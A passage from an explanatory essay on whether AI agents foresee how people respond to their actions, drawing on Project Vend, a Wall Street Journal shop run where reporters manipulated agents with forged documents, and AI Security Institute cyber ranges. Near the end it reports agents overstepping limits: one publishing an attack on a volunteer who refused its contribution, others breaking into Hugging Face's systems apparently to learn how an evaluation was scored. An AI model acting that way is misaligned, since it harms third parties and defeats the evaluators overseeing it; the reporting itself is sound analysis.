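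Some customers already use forecasting systems for questions like these. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in The Straits Times, reports that the start-up Mantic gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its sector and has also worked for the British government. Mantic's co-founder says the most advanced models can come up with their own questions about the future as well as answer them. That would help planners, who can't ask for the probability of a countermeasure nobody has thought of. But ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments supply the questions, so their scores don't measure how well a system decides what to ask.

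### A shopkeeper and its customers

A system that runs a business has to forecast how people will respond to its actions and then deal with their actual responses. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic described an experiment with the testing company Andon Labs in which one of its Claude models ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat.

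Employees soon found that they could talk the model into discounts. It gave some items away and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic's employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When somebody pointed this out, the model agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

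The model could evidently follow the argument that the discount made no sense, but this didn't change its behaviour for long. This resembles the gap between understanding and action that Riemer and colleagues describe. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests. If so, it may have given discounts even when it could have predicted that customers would take advantage.

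In a second phase later in 2025, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better tools and added another AI agent as manager. After that, the shop rarely lost money in any week. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Such procedures protect an AI shopkeeper from customers even if the AI doesn't foresee what they will try.

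Less friendly customers were harder to handle. The Wall Street Journal ran a version of the shop in its newsroom in late 2025, and reporters persuaded the model to give its goods away. After an AI manager took over supervision, the reporters used forged company documents to convince the agents that the manager had lost its authority. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The agents failed to anticipate that the reporters would change their method in response to the new defence. Both experiments used models from 2025, and neither measured the models' theory of mind, so they can't show whether models with higher scores would have lost less money.

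### Defenders in tests and in the world

Tests of dangerous capabilities often leave out the opponent. The UK AI Security Institute measures how far models get in attacks on simulated computer networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In its April 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the institute noted that its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize models for actions that would normally set off an alarm. A good result on such a range shows technical skill and persistence, but not whether the model would foresee that a security team might notice the attack and block it.

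Outside such tests, people respond to AI systems' actions. In February 2026, a volunteer who maintains the software library Matplotlib refused a contribution from an autonomous agent, which then published an article attacking him. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Axios reported that OpenAI afterwards paused part of its training for two weeks, and that a US senator opened an inquiry into the breach. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored. That finding about motive doesn't show that they foresaw the pause or the inquiry. The article about the volunteer likewise shows only that the agent reacted after he refused. The agents in both cases may still have expected a response and acted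 anyway. To find out, investigators would need a record of what the agents predicted before they acted.
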